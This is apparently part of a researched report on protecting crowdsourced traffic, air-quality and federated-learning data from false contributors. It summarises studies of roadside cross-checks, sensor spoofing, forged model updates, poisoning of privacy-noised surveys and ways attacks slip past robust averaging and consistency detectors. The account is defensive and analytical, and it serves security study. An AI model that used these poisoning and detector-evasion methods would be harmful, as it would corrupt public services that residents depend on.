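A vehicle count and a congestion value measure different things, so the check relies on how the two normally vary together at each camera:

1. The program averages the congestion on all road links within about 16 metres of the camera.
2. From several days of data, it learns how much congestion usually accompanies a given vehicle count there.
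3. For each new period, it calculates z, the amount by which the reported congestion exceeds what the count suggests, scaled to the normal variation at that camera.
4. It subtracts an allowance k for noise and treats negative results as zero: u = max(0, z − k).
5. It adds up u over a recent window and divides the sum by a threshold h, learned separately for each camera. A result above 1.2 raises an alarm.

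A small mismatch can trigger the alarm if it persists, because the sum accumulates over time, while one odd frame has little effect. Suppose, using invented values, that the normal variation at a camera is 0.02, k is 1 and h is 9. False congestion of 0.05 raises z by 2.5 and adds 1.5 to the sum in each period, so the alarm comes in the seventh period, when the sum first exceeds h. False congestion of 0.10 adds 4 each time and triggers the alarm in the third. False congestion of 0.01 raises z by only 0.5, which the allowance cancels unless noise pushes in the same direction.

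The results from 223 cameras follow the same pattern.

| Congestion added to the feed | Fall in speed on a street with a free-flow speed of 50 km/h | Cameras that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 km/h | 18.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 km/h | 91.5% |
| 0.10 | 5 km/h | About 99% |

These distortions are small. A false jam at 8 km/h, the speed Waze showed at the Technion, would add 0.84 on an otherwise free-flowing street of this kind. Many of the cameras that missed the 0.05 attack were close together, several near the approach to the Queensboro Bridge. Tavori and colleagues suggest that traffic there may vary differently from traffic elsewhere.

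### How far the detection rates can be trusted

The researchers recorded TomTom's feed and the camera data from 21 to 29 April 2025, then simulated an attack by adding a constant to the recorded congestion from midnight on 26 April onwards. They didn't send false data to TomTom. The detection rates therefore apply once false data have changed the feed. They don't show how many false contributors that would take, or whether TomTom's own filters would stop them.

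The recorded camera counts also stayed the same during the simulated attack. In a real attack, some drivers would avoid the false jam, so the camera would count fewer vehicles and the mismatch with the crowd data would widen. A real attack might therefore be easier to detect than the simulated one.

But the simulated attack lasted for days, whereas the false jams on Waze usually disappeared within half an hour of the last false reading. Tavori and colleagues smoothed the data over long periods because this made the two sources agree better, but smoothing delays an alarm. They didn't test a brief attack or report how long the alarms took. A large false jam might still trigger the alarm quickly.

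The choice of cameras makes the system look more reliable than it would be in daily use. The team removed 42 of the 265 usable cameras because their feeds were unstable. Some of those feeds had gaps or erratic counts that could raise alarms without any attack. If none of the 42 could have detected the 0.05 attack, the detection rate across all 265 cameras would be about 77%.

Removing cameras that give false alarms also leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Even one false alarm per camera every 100 days would mean about two a day across 223 cameras. The program learned its baseline from Monday-to-Friday data, but the simulated attack began on a Saturday, when vehicle counts and congestion may be related differently. Some cameras may have been removed because they raised alarms for this reason. A longer trial, with the cameras chosen before the test days, would give a better estimate of the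 false-alarm rate.

The detector can flag only exaggerated congestion. If false contributors reported fast speeds to hide a real jam, z would be negative and step 4 would set it to zero. A second detector could check for negative values, but Tavori and colleagues did not test one.

An alarm also doesn't show which source is wrong. A dirty camera lens that hides half the cars produces the same mismatch as false congestion reports. So does snow, when a few cars move slowly along a nearly empty road. The team treats an alarm as a reason for someone to inspect the data, which seems right.

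### Streets without a camera

Tavori and colleagues propose using nearby cameras to check GPS data for locations without a camera. If the GPS feed shows heavy congestion but none of those cameras detects unusually many vehicles, the system flags the report as suspicious.

To test this, they treated each working camera as if it were missing. They looked at its busy periods, when its count was high for that camera, and checked whether any of its five nearest neighbours was busy in the same period or the one before. For the median camera, the neighbours missed only 3.32% of busy periods.

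This appears to be the source of the 96.68% that the team quotes for blind spots. They describe it as a share of locations in the abstract and a share of time periods in the introduction, but it matches the result for the median camera. On average, the neighbours missed 8.67% of a camera's busy periods, so the mean success rate is about 91%. For about 15% of the cameras, the neighbours missed more than a fifth of the busy periods. Several of these cameras were near bridges and tunnels, where traffic depends partly on roads outside Manhattan.

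The test included no attack, so it measured how often a real jam would look suspicious but not how often the check would catch a false one. The check can catch a false jam only when the neighbours are quiet, and busy periods were common. The team studied two intersections more closely and counted 580 busy five-minute periods at one and 636 at the other, out of 2,592 in nine days. Each intersection was therefore busy for nearly a quarter of the time.

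If each neighbour were busy a fifth of the time, independently of the others, at least one of five neighbours would be busy 67% of the time, and the check would accept a false jam in those periods. With 12 neighbours, the number the team used for one of the two intersections, the figure rises to 93%. Real streets tend to be busy at the same hours, so the check would probably catch most false jams at night and few in the rush hour.

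### False slowdowns on a freeway

Neighbouring sensors can also protect a forecast. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that predict traffic from fixed road sensors. These independent sensors can be falsified too. The most common type is a wire loop in the road surface, and a nearby attacker can use electromagnetic interference to make it register a car that isn't there or miss one that is.

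Zhang's attacker controls only a few sensors and wants one route to look slow. This is live manipulation, since the model has already been trained. The attack program searches for false readings that minimise

distance of the forecast from a jam + λ₁ × size of the changes + λ₂ × disagreement with neighbours + λ₃ × abruptness over time

The last two terms make the false slowdown look like real congestion, which usually spreads along a road and builds up gradually.

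In the main example, the attacker targets a five-sensor corridor on a San Francisco Bay Area freeway and also alters the readings of the sensors next to it. The false readings fall only from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion.

| Forecast for the corridor | Speed | Time to drive five miles |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 mph | 4.4 minutes |
| No defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes |
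| Adversarial training | 53.9 mph | 5.6 minutes |
| Adversarial training and neighbour check | 60.3 mph | 5.0 minutes |

When false data lowered the reported speed by about 10 mph, the undefended model's forecast was off by 37 mph. Simply repeating the latest reading would have given an error of less than 10 mph. Training the model on examples of the same kind of attack (adversarial training) removed most of the error, and the neighbour check then roughly halved the rest.

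The check compares each reading x with the average of the neighbouring sensors:

r = x − average of neighbours

It does this separately for upstream and downstream sensors, and also looks for unnatural changes over time. A small neural network uses these differences to give the sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The forecasting model receives the score along with the original reading and learns to rely less on suspicious sensors. Zhang preferred this to replacing the reading with the neighbours' average, which discards information and fails if the attacker has altered the neighbours' readings too.

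Across five models and three sets of road data, the neighbour check improved on adversarial training alone in 13 of 15 cases. The improvement is more convincing because the attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the model and the defence. But the remaining errors were sometimes large. With both defences, the Graph WaveNet model's average error on the attacked corridor in the Bay Area fell from 41.1 mph to 11.9 mph, but on data from Los Angeles it fell only from 30.5 mph to 26.6 mph.

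The check also weakens as the attacker controls more of the neighbours. In another model tested on the Bay Area data, the error with both defences rose from 12.6 mph when the false slowdown reached one link beyond the corridor to 32.8 mph when it reached three. The check still did better than adversarial training alone, as Zhang emphasises, but an error of 32.8 mph would make the forecast useless.

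Real slowdowns cause false alarms when anomaly detection compares contributors with one another, so Zhang tested whether they also trigger the sensor check. It flagged none of the slowest quarter of genuine readings and 62–100% of the attacked ones. But much of that quarter was probably ordinary rush-hour traffic. A crash that suddenly blocks one road is harder to distinguish from an attack, and Zhang acknowledges that the check could mistake a real event for one.

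A platform could apply the same comparison to speeds from phones, but this study didn't test that. It would probably work less well, because an attacker has to go to three more places to falsify three more loops but can remotely make some false phones appear on the neighbouring streets.

### When the attacker adapts to the detector

If a city always checks the same place, an attacker can target another. Suppose a city has one portable traffic counter and two roads. Drivers would lose 300 hours to an undetected false jam on the main road and 100 hours to one on the side road, and the counter prevents any loss on the road where it is placed. If the counter is always on the main road, the attacker targets the side road and drivers lose 100 hours. If the city instead chooses the road at random each day, with a 75% chance of choosing the main road, the expected loss is 75 hours whichever road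 the attacker targets.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In it, the attacker targets the main road a quarter of the time.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) applies this idea to false traffic data without any independent sensor. The attacker adds false delays to the travel times that drivers see. At each step, the defender sees only the altered times from the last few steps and decides whether to raise an alarm. The attack ends if the alarm is correct, and the defender receives a fixed penalty if it is false.

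The researchers had far too many possible strategies to list, so they added strategies in rounds. In each round, they trained an attack program against the current defence, then a new defence program against the attacks found so far. They then calculated the best mixture of strategies for each side, and stopped when neither side improved much.

Eghtesad and colleagues simulated two artificial road networks and a simplified, 24-junction version of the one in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Their defence did better than the best alternative by 4% on the smaller artificial network, 34% on the larger one and 14% on Sioux Falls. In their results, they write that it limits changes in total travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38%, but in their conclusion they write "to" 34%. The first wording suggests that the defence removed about a third of the damage, and the second that journeys still took about a third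 longer. The second seems more likely because the comparison is with normal traffic, and it would mean that a worst-case attacker could still do a great deal of harm.

The simulated traffic was also unusually regular. The number of vehicles making each trip varied by only 0.05% between runs, and Eghtesad and colleagues describe no accidents or public events. Traffic in any city varies far more, and this variation would make an attack harder to detect and false alarms more common.

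The game doesn't remove the need for an independent source either. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, a service could block untrusted data and rely on historical averages and trusted physical sensors. Without such sensors, it would have only the historical averages, and drivers would get no warning of real jams until the alarm was over.

### Two counters in one air sensor

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already routinely checks crowd data on air quality. PurpleAir makes inexpensive sensors that people install at home to measure fine particles, known as PM2.5. *A model for rapid PM2.5 exposure estimates in wildfire conditions* reports more than 6,500 outdoor PurpleAir sensors in California by the end of 2021, while official monitors are relatively sparse. The EPA shows PurpleAir readings next to official ones on a public map of fires and smoke.

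Many PurpleAir sensors contain two laser particle counters that measure the same air. *Calibration of PurpleAir low-cost particulate matter sensors* discarded low readings (up to 25 micrograms per cubic metre) if the two counters differed by more than 5 micrograms and by more than 20%. If one counter reads 8 and the other 15, perhaps because of dust inside, this rule removes the reading.

The other comparison is with official reference monitors. According to *Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring*, EPA and its partners tested PurpleAir sensors at more than 70 official monitoring sites and developed a national correction. Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya (2026), in *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments*, found that this correction gave the most accurate results in Philadelphia, with a typical error of about 1.6 micrograms.

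These checks were designed to handle sensor error rather than attacks. EPA developed the correction because its scientists found that the sensors consistently read too high. An attacker who invents both counters' values can make them agree. If the real value is 5 and the attacker sends 20 and 21, the reading passes and gets the same correction as any other. Smoke from a barbecue under the sensor could also pass, because it would reach both counters.

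In *On the Security and Data Integrity of Low-Cost Sensor Networks* (2018), Luo, Zhang and colleagues examined a popular air-quality network that they did not name. Each sensor had two laser counters but sent both sets of readings over the same unencrypted connection, and the network's server did not properly verify which device had sent them. The researchers bought their own sensors and replaced the readings with fabricated ones, which the system accepted. They concluded that someone could, in principle, do the same to every sensor in the network. They reported the flaws to the company and were working with it to fix them, so the network may be safer now.

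Luo and colleagues found that designers of such networks rarely considered security. Two counters are a good defence against a broken part because they seldom fail in the same way at the same time. But an attacker who controls their shared connection controls both counters, so they are effectively one source in an attack.

A live comparison with a reference monitor would be harder to defeat, but it would work only near the monitor. The researchers who calibrated PurpleAir sensors matched them with official monitors up to 2 km away, but pollution can vary sharply within that distance. A high reading 1 km from a monitor showing clean air could be false or could come from a bonfire. According to AirNow's *Fire and Smoke Map*, EPA does not use data from such sensors for regulation, which limits what an attacker could gain. False data could still lead someone to stay indoors unnecessarily or to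 go running in smoke.

### Cost, coverage and surveillance

Checking phone data with existing cameras can be fairly cheap. In the Columbia study, one computer with two powerful graphics processors counted the vehicles in the camera images. A city without cameras would have to install and maintain them, and doing so on every street would eliminate the saving that made phone data attractive.

Most cities would therefore put sensors on important roads, which usually have plenty of phones sending accurate data already. A quiet street, where one phone sending false data can make a jam appear, is unlikely to have sensors or many other phones. Portable counters could help there, especially against data poisoning. A counter left on the street for a few days has a good chance of exposing a false rush hour that a model has learned, but a false jam in live data would probably be gone before anyone brought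 a counter.

Attackers also target permanent sensors. Traffic Technology Today reported in August 2026 that Israeli intelligence had watched Tehran's traffic cameras for years and used them to track Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, before the strike that killed him. The article does not suggest that anyone falsified the images. However, an intruder who can watch a camera may also be able to switch it off or alter its feed, and anyone can already see from New York's public frames which cameras are out of service.

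The Tehran example also shows how independent sensors can reduce privacy. Location proofs collect information about contributors, but a camera records everyone who passes, including people who have never used the service. Blurring may not be enough to protect them. In *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (2025), researchers examined about 25 million New York dashcam images with obscured pedestrians and could easily infer that some of the pedestrians belonged to sensitive groups.

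Those images came from cameras in cars, and New York's low-resolution traffic frames probably reveal less. The Manhattan check also needs only a vehicle count, so a camera could count the vehicles and delete each frame immediately, though residents would have to trust the city to keep deleting them. An induction loop in the road counts vehicles without taking pictures.

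## What changes when devices send model updates or deliberately blurred data?

Cameras and location histories help a platform detect false data, but they also reveal private information about residents. Two methods let the platform collect less. In federated learning, phones and watches keep their readings and send only changes to a model. With local differential privacy, they add random noise to each answer before sending it. Both methods make it harder for the platform to learn about an individual resident, and therefore harder to check what a false contributor sends.

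### One round on people's watches

Suppose a city wants a model that can tell walking from cycling by the movements of people's watches. One round of federated training works like this:

1. The server picks n watches and sends them the current model, which is a list of numbers θₜ.
2. Each watch k trains the model on its own recordings and gets slightly different numbers, θₖ.
3. The watch sends back only the difference, called an update: Δₖ = θₖ − θₜ.
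4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/n) Σ Δₖ

The server then repeats the process with other watches, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. This method is called federated averaging. Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, and Apple uses it for Siri's speech recognition, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

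If devices sent raw recordings, the server could reject a "walk" at 50 km/h. It can't check a model update this way, because an update may contain a million numbers with no units or physical limits. An unusual update may be forged, or it may come from someone who walks with a stick.

Updates can still reveal something about the recordings behind them, so some systems also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

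| Watch | True update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50, +20 | 72 |
| B | 3 | −50, +90 | 43 |
| C | 7 | −20, −90 | −103 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Real systems draw the random numbers from a range so large that the masked values reveal nothing about the updates. If watch C sent −500 instead of 7, the sum would be −495. The server might detect a problem, but it couldn't tell which watch was responsible. It also couldn't take a median or compare the watches' updates, because both require the individual values.

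### False data and forged updates

A dishonest contributor can attack federated learning by giving the device false training data or by forging the model update. To supply false data, the contributor might strap the watch to a dog or label bicycle rides as walks, and the app then trains on that data as usual. Forging an update requires no recordings, but it does require a modified app or a program that imitates the app.

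Forged updates are more dangerous than false data because training limits what false data can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model containing the function max(x, y). Its slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no false data can make training produce a slope of 40, but a forger can put any number in the update. If the server takes a plain average, a forger can ruin the model in one round by multiplying an update by 10²⁰.

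In a simulation, Prud'Homme and Kantarci used false data to attack activity classifiers. A federated version of such a classifier would also face forged model updates.

Zheng and Li tested both attacks on the same kind of forecast, using Telecom Italia's records of texts, calls and internet traffic in Milan and the province of Trentino. From each area they took 100 grid cells, treated each cell's base station as one contributor, and made 20 of the stations malicious. Each malicious station had its own data and the current shared model but no information about the other stations' data, and the stations did not communicate with one another.

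In the first test, a central server collected the stations' records. The malicious stations altered their own values by up to 20% of their usual range, and the mean squared error for texts in Milan rose from 0.32 to 0.58. Zheng and Li then removed the records in which demand jumped most from one moment to the next, since real demand seldom jumps so sharply, and the error fell to 0.34. The same filter made the error worse for calls in Trentino. The server could apply the filter only because it had the stations' records.

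In the federated test, each malicious station calculated the last change to the shared model and reversed it. It then trained further to increase the error on its own data and multiplied the result, typically by 1,000. Because they all started from the same reversed change, the malicious stations pushed the model in a similar direction without coordinating. With plain averaging, the error for texts in Milan rose from 0.37 to about 1.6 billion.

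### Medians, trimming and clipping

If the server can see individual updates, it can replace the plain average with a rule that limits extreme values. Suppose ten watches take part in a round, and consider one of the model's numbers. Eight honest watches send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two forgers want the number to rise less, or to fall.

| Rule | Result if the forgers each send −20 | Result if they each send 0.5 |
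|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.2 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average after clipping to between −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The median and the trimmed mean limit the forgers' effect to 0.05, however extreme their values. Clipping allows a larger effect here, but it is simpler and needs no comparison between watches. For an update with many numbers, the server measures the length of the whole list (the square root of the sum of the squares). If the length exceeds a limit τ, the server shrinks every number in proportion:

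Δ becomes Δ × τ / ‖Δ‖

Zheng and Li tested several of these rules against their forged updates. They also tested Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, and a check that rejects updates much larger than the median.

| Mean squared error in forecasts of text messages | Milan | Trentino |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.37 | 2.23 |
| Attack, plain average | 1.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
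| Attack, trimmed mean | 350,000 | 120,000 |
| Attack, size check | 0.49 | 3.14 |
| Attack, size check and Multi-Krum | 0.43 | 4.25 |

The trimmed mean failed because the server picked ten stations at random in each round. On average two were malicious, and the trimmed mean dropped the two highest and two lowest values, but about a third of rounds would include three or more malicious stations. The median can withstand up to four malicious stations out of ten, but Zheng and Li calculate a chance of over 90% that at least one of 100 rounds would include five or more. One such round is enough to corrupt the model when the malicious stations multiply their updates by 1,000.

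Most of the protection came from the size check, which forced the malicious stations to send smaller updates. The check allowed updates up to 40 times the median size because honest updates vary a great deal. Zheng and Li put the damage remaining after the defences were combined at about 20%. This is a fair summary for Milan, but for texts in Trentino the error was still 41% to 92% above normal, depending on the defence.

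### When honest devices look like outliers

Adding Multi-Krum in Trentino raised the error from 3.14 to 4.25. Zheng and Li suggest that such rules can discard useful information along with the forgeries. A base station in a ski resort may have a demand pattern that no other station shares, and a rule that favours agreement would tend to remove that pattern.

Trimming could also exclude honest people whose data is unusual. Suppose all ten watches are honest, nine send values near 1.0, and the tenth, worn by a wheelchair user, sends −2.0. A trimmed mean will discard the tenth value in every round. The model may then never learn how a wheelchair moves, and a city that used it to count how residents get around would miscount wheelchair users, the people it already knows least about. Clipping would shrink the unusual update but still use it.

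Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules without any attack, using 1,000 devices with differing data to train a model that classifies small photographs. Plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps only one update per round, reached 46.9%. But, as with the trucks in Melbourne, a good overall score doesn't show that the trimmed mean handled unusual devices well.

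### Would a real attacker control enough devices?

Much of the research assumes that attackers control 20% or more of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who included two researchers at Google, argue that this is unrealistic. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent a network of already compromised phones, then avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. People able to do all that could make more money by stealing passwords than by poisoning the model.

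Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on malicious devices at 0.1% of all devices for attacks that use false data and 0.01% for attacks that send forged updates. The server chooses only a few devices for each training round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, a malicious device takes part in one round in 200 on average.

The tests of these conditions used handwriting, photographs and shopping records, with at least 1,000 devices and attacks stronger than earlier ones. With clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of the devices were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending forged updates, accuracy fell by less than 5% under clipping and was unaffected under the other two rules. Clipping also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares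 every pair of updates. Limiting how much data each device could use for training was highly effective against false data.

The case for plain averaging, with no defence, is weaker. The paper's introduction reports that forged updates from 0.01% of devices lower accuracy on handwriting data from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section reports a loss of only about two points. On shopping records, the introduction reports a fall from 85.4% to 76.4%. These losses are too large to ignore, so the evidence supports simple defences rather than none.

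The whole argument depends on the attacker having few devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the service already has adequate protection against Sybil attacks, and they advise a company with millions of fake accounts to improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reject that assumption. An attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's phone, because one computer can imitate many phones with an emulator. Their fake devices have no data and know only the shared model w that the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model w′, such as a random one, and each fake device sends

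λ(w′ − w)

This pulls the shared model towards the useless one, and λ is a large number that strengthens the pull. When Cao and Gong added 10% fake devices to a federation trained on shopping records, accuracy fell by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean and knew exactly how many values to trim.

Cao and Gong also object that random selection protects a model only on average. A forger might be selected just before training ends, leaving no time for honest updates to repair the damage. The 2021 tests would have missed this because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A platform could avoid the problem by keeping the best earlier version, if it had trustworthy test data to identify that version.

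A city service is likely to have far fewer users than a phone keyboard. Researchers once ran 1,000 virtual cars on Waze from a single server, and the table shows what share of a service that many fake devices would make up.

| Service (illustrative) | Genuine devices | Share held by 1,000 fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard | 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| City traffic app | 100,000 | 1% |
| Neighbourhood noise survey | 2,000 | 33% |

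The keyboard meets the conditions easily, the traffic app may meet them with clipping, and the noise survey doesn't. Even if attestation forced the attacker to use real phones, they could control a tenth of the survey's devices with 223 phones, which would cost about $5,600 at $25 each.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion also covers only attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. A rule that protects average accuracy may not stop an attacker who wants a false forecast for one street and needs many devices only on that street.

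The contributors in Zheng and Li's attack, by contrast, were base stations, which belong to phone companies and have professional staff. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that anyone would take over such organisations for long enough to forge updates. It is hard to imagine one station in five being malicious unless the phone company is itself the attacker. The experiment is better evidence of what forged updates can do than of what is likely to happen to a mobile network.

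### Small pushes in the same direction

In the example with ten watches, a trimmed mean still let the forgers lower the result by 0.05. If they push down in every round, the effects can add up to 5 over 100 rounds, although honest updates may pull the model back. The effects cancel out if the forgers alternate between pushing down and pushing up.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect in this way. They added one fake device for every five genuine ones and tracked whether each number in the fake updates was positive or negative. Late in training, more than 35% of the signs flipped from one round to the next under Cao and Gong's attack, and more than 40% under another well-known attack.

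Their own attack randomly chooses a plus or minus sign for each number in the model at the start, then keeps pushing the numbers in those directions. After each round, the fake devices check whether the shared model has moved that way. If it hasn't, the server has probably been filtering out their updates, so they send smaller ones. They don't need to know which defence the server uses.

Xie and colleagues report that the attack defeated eight defences on five standard datasets, and in many cases left the model no better than guessing. One of the eight checks for devices whose updates are inconsistent over time, but the fake devices pass because their updates are so consistent. They then designed a detector for unusually consistent updates, and got past it by flipping a few signs at random in each round.

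This weakens the case for robust averaging where fake devices are plentiful, but it doesn't refute the claim that simple defences work where such devices are rare. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr themselves helped to write a critical review of the defences, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025). (Khan's group is not the one that sent false data to Strava and Fitbit.) The review found that about 30% of the studies it surveyed tested a defence only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. It re-examined three defences and showed that such shortcuts had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

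A city buying a federated learning system advertised as robust should ask for a test on data like its own, with as many fake devices as an attacker could realistically register.

### Why blurred answers magnify a lie

Local differential privacy is older and simpler than federated learning. In its basic form, randomised response, each phone answers a yes/no question truthfully with probability p and gives the opposite answer with probability q = 1 − p. Nobody can be sure whether any one person's answer is true, but the platform can correct the total.

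Suppose a city asks 1,000 phones whether their owners cycled today, and 100 did. With p = 0.75, about 75 of the cyclists say yes, and so do about 225 of the other 900. The platform receives 300 yeses and calculates

estimate = (yeses − q × phones) / (p − q) = (300 − 250) / 0.5 = 100

Now 20 false contributors join and all say yes, without adding any noise. The platform receives 320 yeses from 1,020 phones, and its estimate rises to (320 − 255) / 0.5 = 130. The 20 false contributors have added 30 cyclists. Dividing by p − q is necessary to undo the noise in honest answers, but it also magnifies answers that had no noise in them. Each false yes counts as

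(1 − q) / (p − q)

people. Stronger privacy means a smaller gap between p and q, and so a larger multiplier.

| Chance of a truthful answer | One false yes counts as | 20 false yeses add | Typical random error with 1,000 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no privacy) | 1 person | 20 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.5 people | 30 | 27 |
| 60% | 3 people | 60 | 77 |
| 55% | 5.5 people | 110 | 157 |

The last column shows why the platform may not notice the false contributors. At 55%, they more than double the estimated number of cyclists, but chance alone could easily produce an error that large. Repeating the survey every day would average out the chance errors, but the false answers would continue to bias the estimate in the same direction.

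Researchers measure the protection by the privacy budget ε, where e^ε = p/q. A lower budget means more noise. When p is 75%, ε is about 1.1, and when p is 55%, ε is about 0.2.

Questions with many possible answers can be worse. Cao and Gong, with Jinyuan Jia, studied them in a 2021 paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*. Their attacker adds fake users to make chosen items look more common than they are, and the most effective attack skips the noise and sends whichever reports raise the estimates most. In the simplest method for k possible answers, one false report of the chosen answer counts as

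1 + (k − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

people. If a city asks which of 100 streets someone cycled along and sets ε to 1, a single false report counts as about 59 people. Other methods handle long lists better, but the 2021 paper found the same general conflict between privacy and security. The countermeasures it tested worked in some situations and not in others.

### Blurred answers and reliability weights

A platform could try to limit false contributors by giving reliable people more weight, as the truth-discovery method CRH does. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing*, show that noise can undermine this too. (This is not the pair who attacked the Telecom Italia forecasts.)

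In the simulation, 15% of contributors were malicious. They knew the platform's method and could see the blurred answers of 30% of the honest contributors. They calculated which answers would overturn the most results without lowering their own weights, then all submitted those same answers. They ended up with higher weights than the honest contributors. This is probably because noise makes honest contributors disagree with the consensus at random, while malicious contributors add no noise and disagree only where it helps them.

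The answers were labels, not sensor readings. In one dataset, 64 people judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. In the other, 110 people judged what 300 tweets expressed about the weather. In the smile dataset, the share of wrong results after the attack was 86.4% higher at a privacy budget of 1.0 than at 3.0. With two possible answers, a budget of 1.0 corresponds to truthful answers about 73% of the time, and a budget of 3.0 to about 95%.

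Some of that increase would have happened without any attack, because the measure counts every wrong result and noisier answers produce more of them. But the attack also outperformed simpler ones by a wider margin as the noise increased, which suggests that the noise helped the attackers.

Zheng and colleagues' defence searches for the group of contributors whose removal would undo most of the damage. It did better than the grouped median that Fang and colleagues proposed for data without noise. On the smiles, its AUC was 0.9 at a budget of 2.8 but only 0.73 at a budget of 1.0, where guessing would score 0.5. A platform that removed people using the weaker ranking would lose many honest contributors. Like Fang and colleagues' removal method, the defence requires knowing how many contributors are malicious.

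If residents trust the platform with their exact answers, it can add noise to the published total instead. A false yes then counts as only one person, because the platform doesn't have to correct for noise in individual answers. Local noise is for platforms that residents don't trust, but it makes the total more vulnerable to residents who lie.

### Checking a value without seeing it

Cryptography can restore some of the lost checks. In a zero-knowledge proof, a device convinces the server that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. A range proof shows that the value lies between two limits.

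One way to build a range proof uses binary digits. To prove that a hidden speed x is between 0 and 127 km/h, the phone seals x and seven digits b₀ to b₆ in cryptographic commitments, which it can't change later and the server can't read. It then proves two things about the sealed values:

- each digit satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1;
- x = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 64b₆.

A seven-digit binary number can't exceed 127, so the server can confirm that x is within the range. A reported bus speed of 2,350 km/h would fail this check.

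In federated learning, each device can similarly prove that its update is within the clipping limit. The server can then add up the masked updates without letting in any that exceed the limit. In the earlier example, watch C could no longer hide −500 in the sum. *RoFL*, which Hidde Lycklama and colleagues published in 2023, combines secure aggregation with proofs of this kind. These proofs are useful because clipping is a simple defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues found sufficient when attackers are few. A median or trimmed mean of hidden updates would need much more complex cryptography, because the server would have to sort values it can't read.

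The work a device must do depends on how many numbers it has to prove something about. A single speed needs seven digits. If a watch separately proved each number in a model with a million numbers, each limited to eight digits, it would need eight million digits in every round. Cryptographers can combine many proofs into one short message, which reduces the data sent, but the watch still has to do most of the calculation on a small battery. Range proofs are therefore much more practical for a traffic or noise reading than for a large neural network.

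Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh proposed in 2017, reduces the work by using several servers. Each device splits its value into random-looking shares, one per server, and the servers together check that the value is in range without any of them seeing it. Residents' answers stay private as long as at least one server is honest, so a city would have to find a second organisation to run a server and make sure the two did not pool their shares.

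Devices can also prove that they added the noise that local differential privacy requires. A malicious contributor could still give a false answer but could no longer skip the noise, so on average each false report would count as one person. In the example with 100 streets, this would reduce the effect of a false report from 59 people to one.

Like a signed reading, a reading with a valid range proof can still be false. For example, a device can report a speed of 10 km/h, which is within the allowed range, when traffic on the street is moving at 50 km/h.
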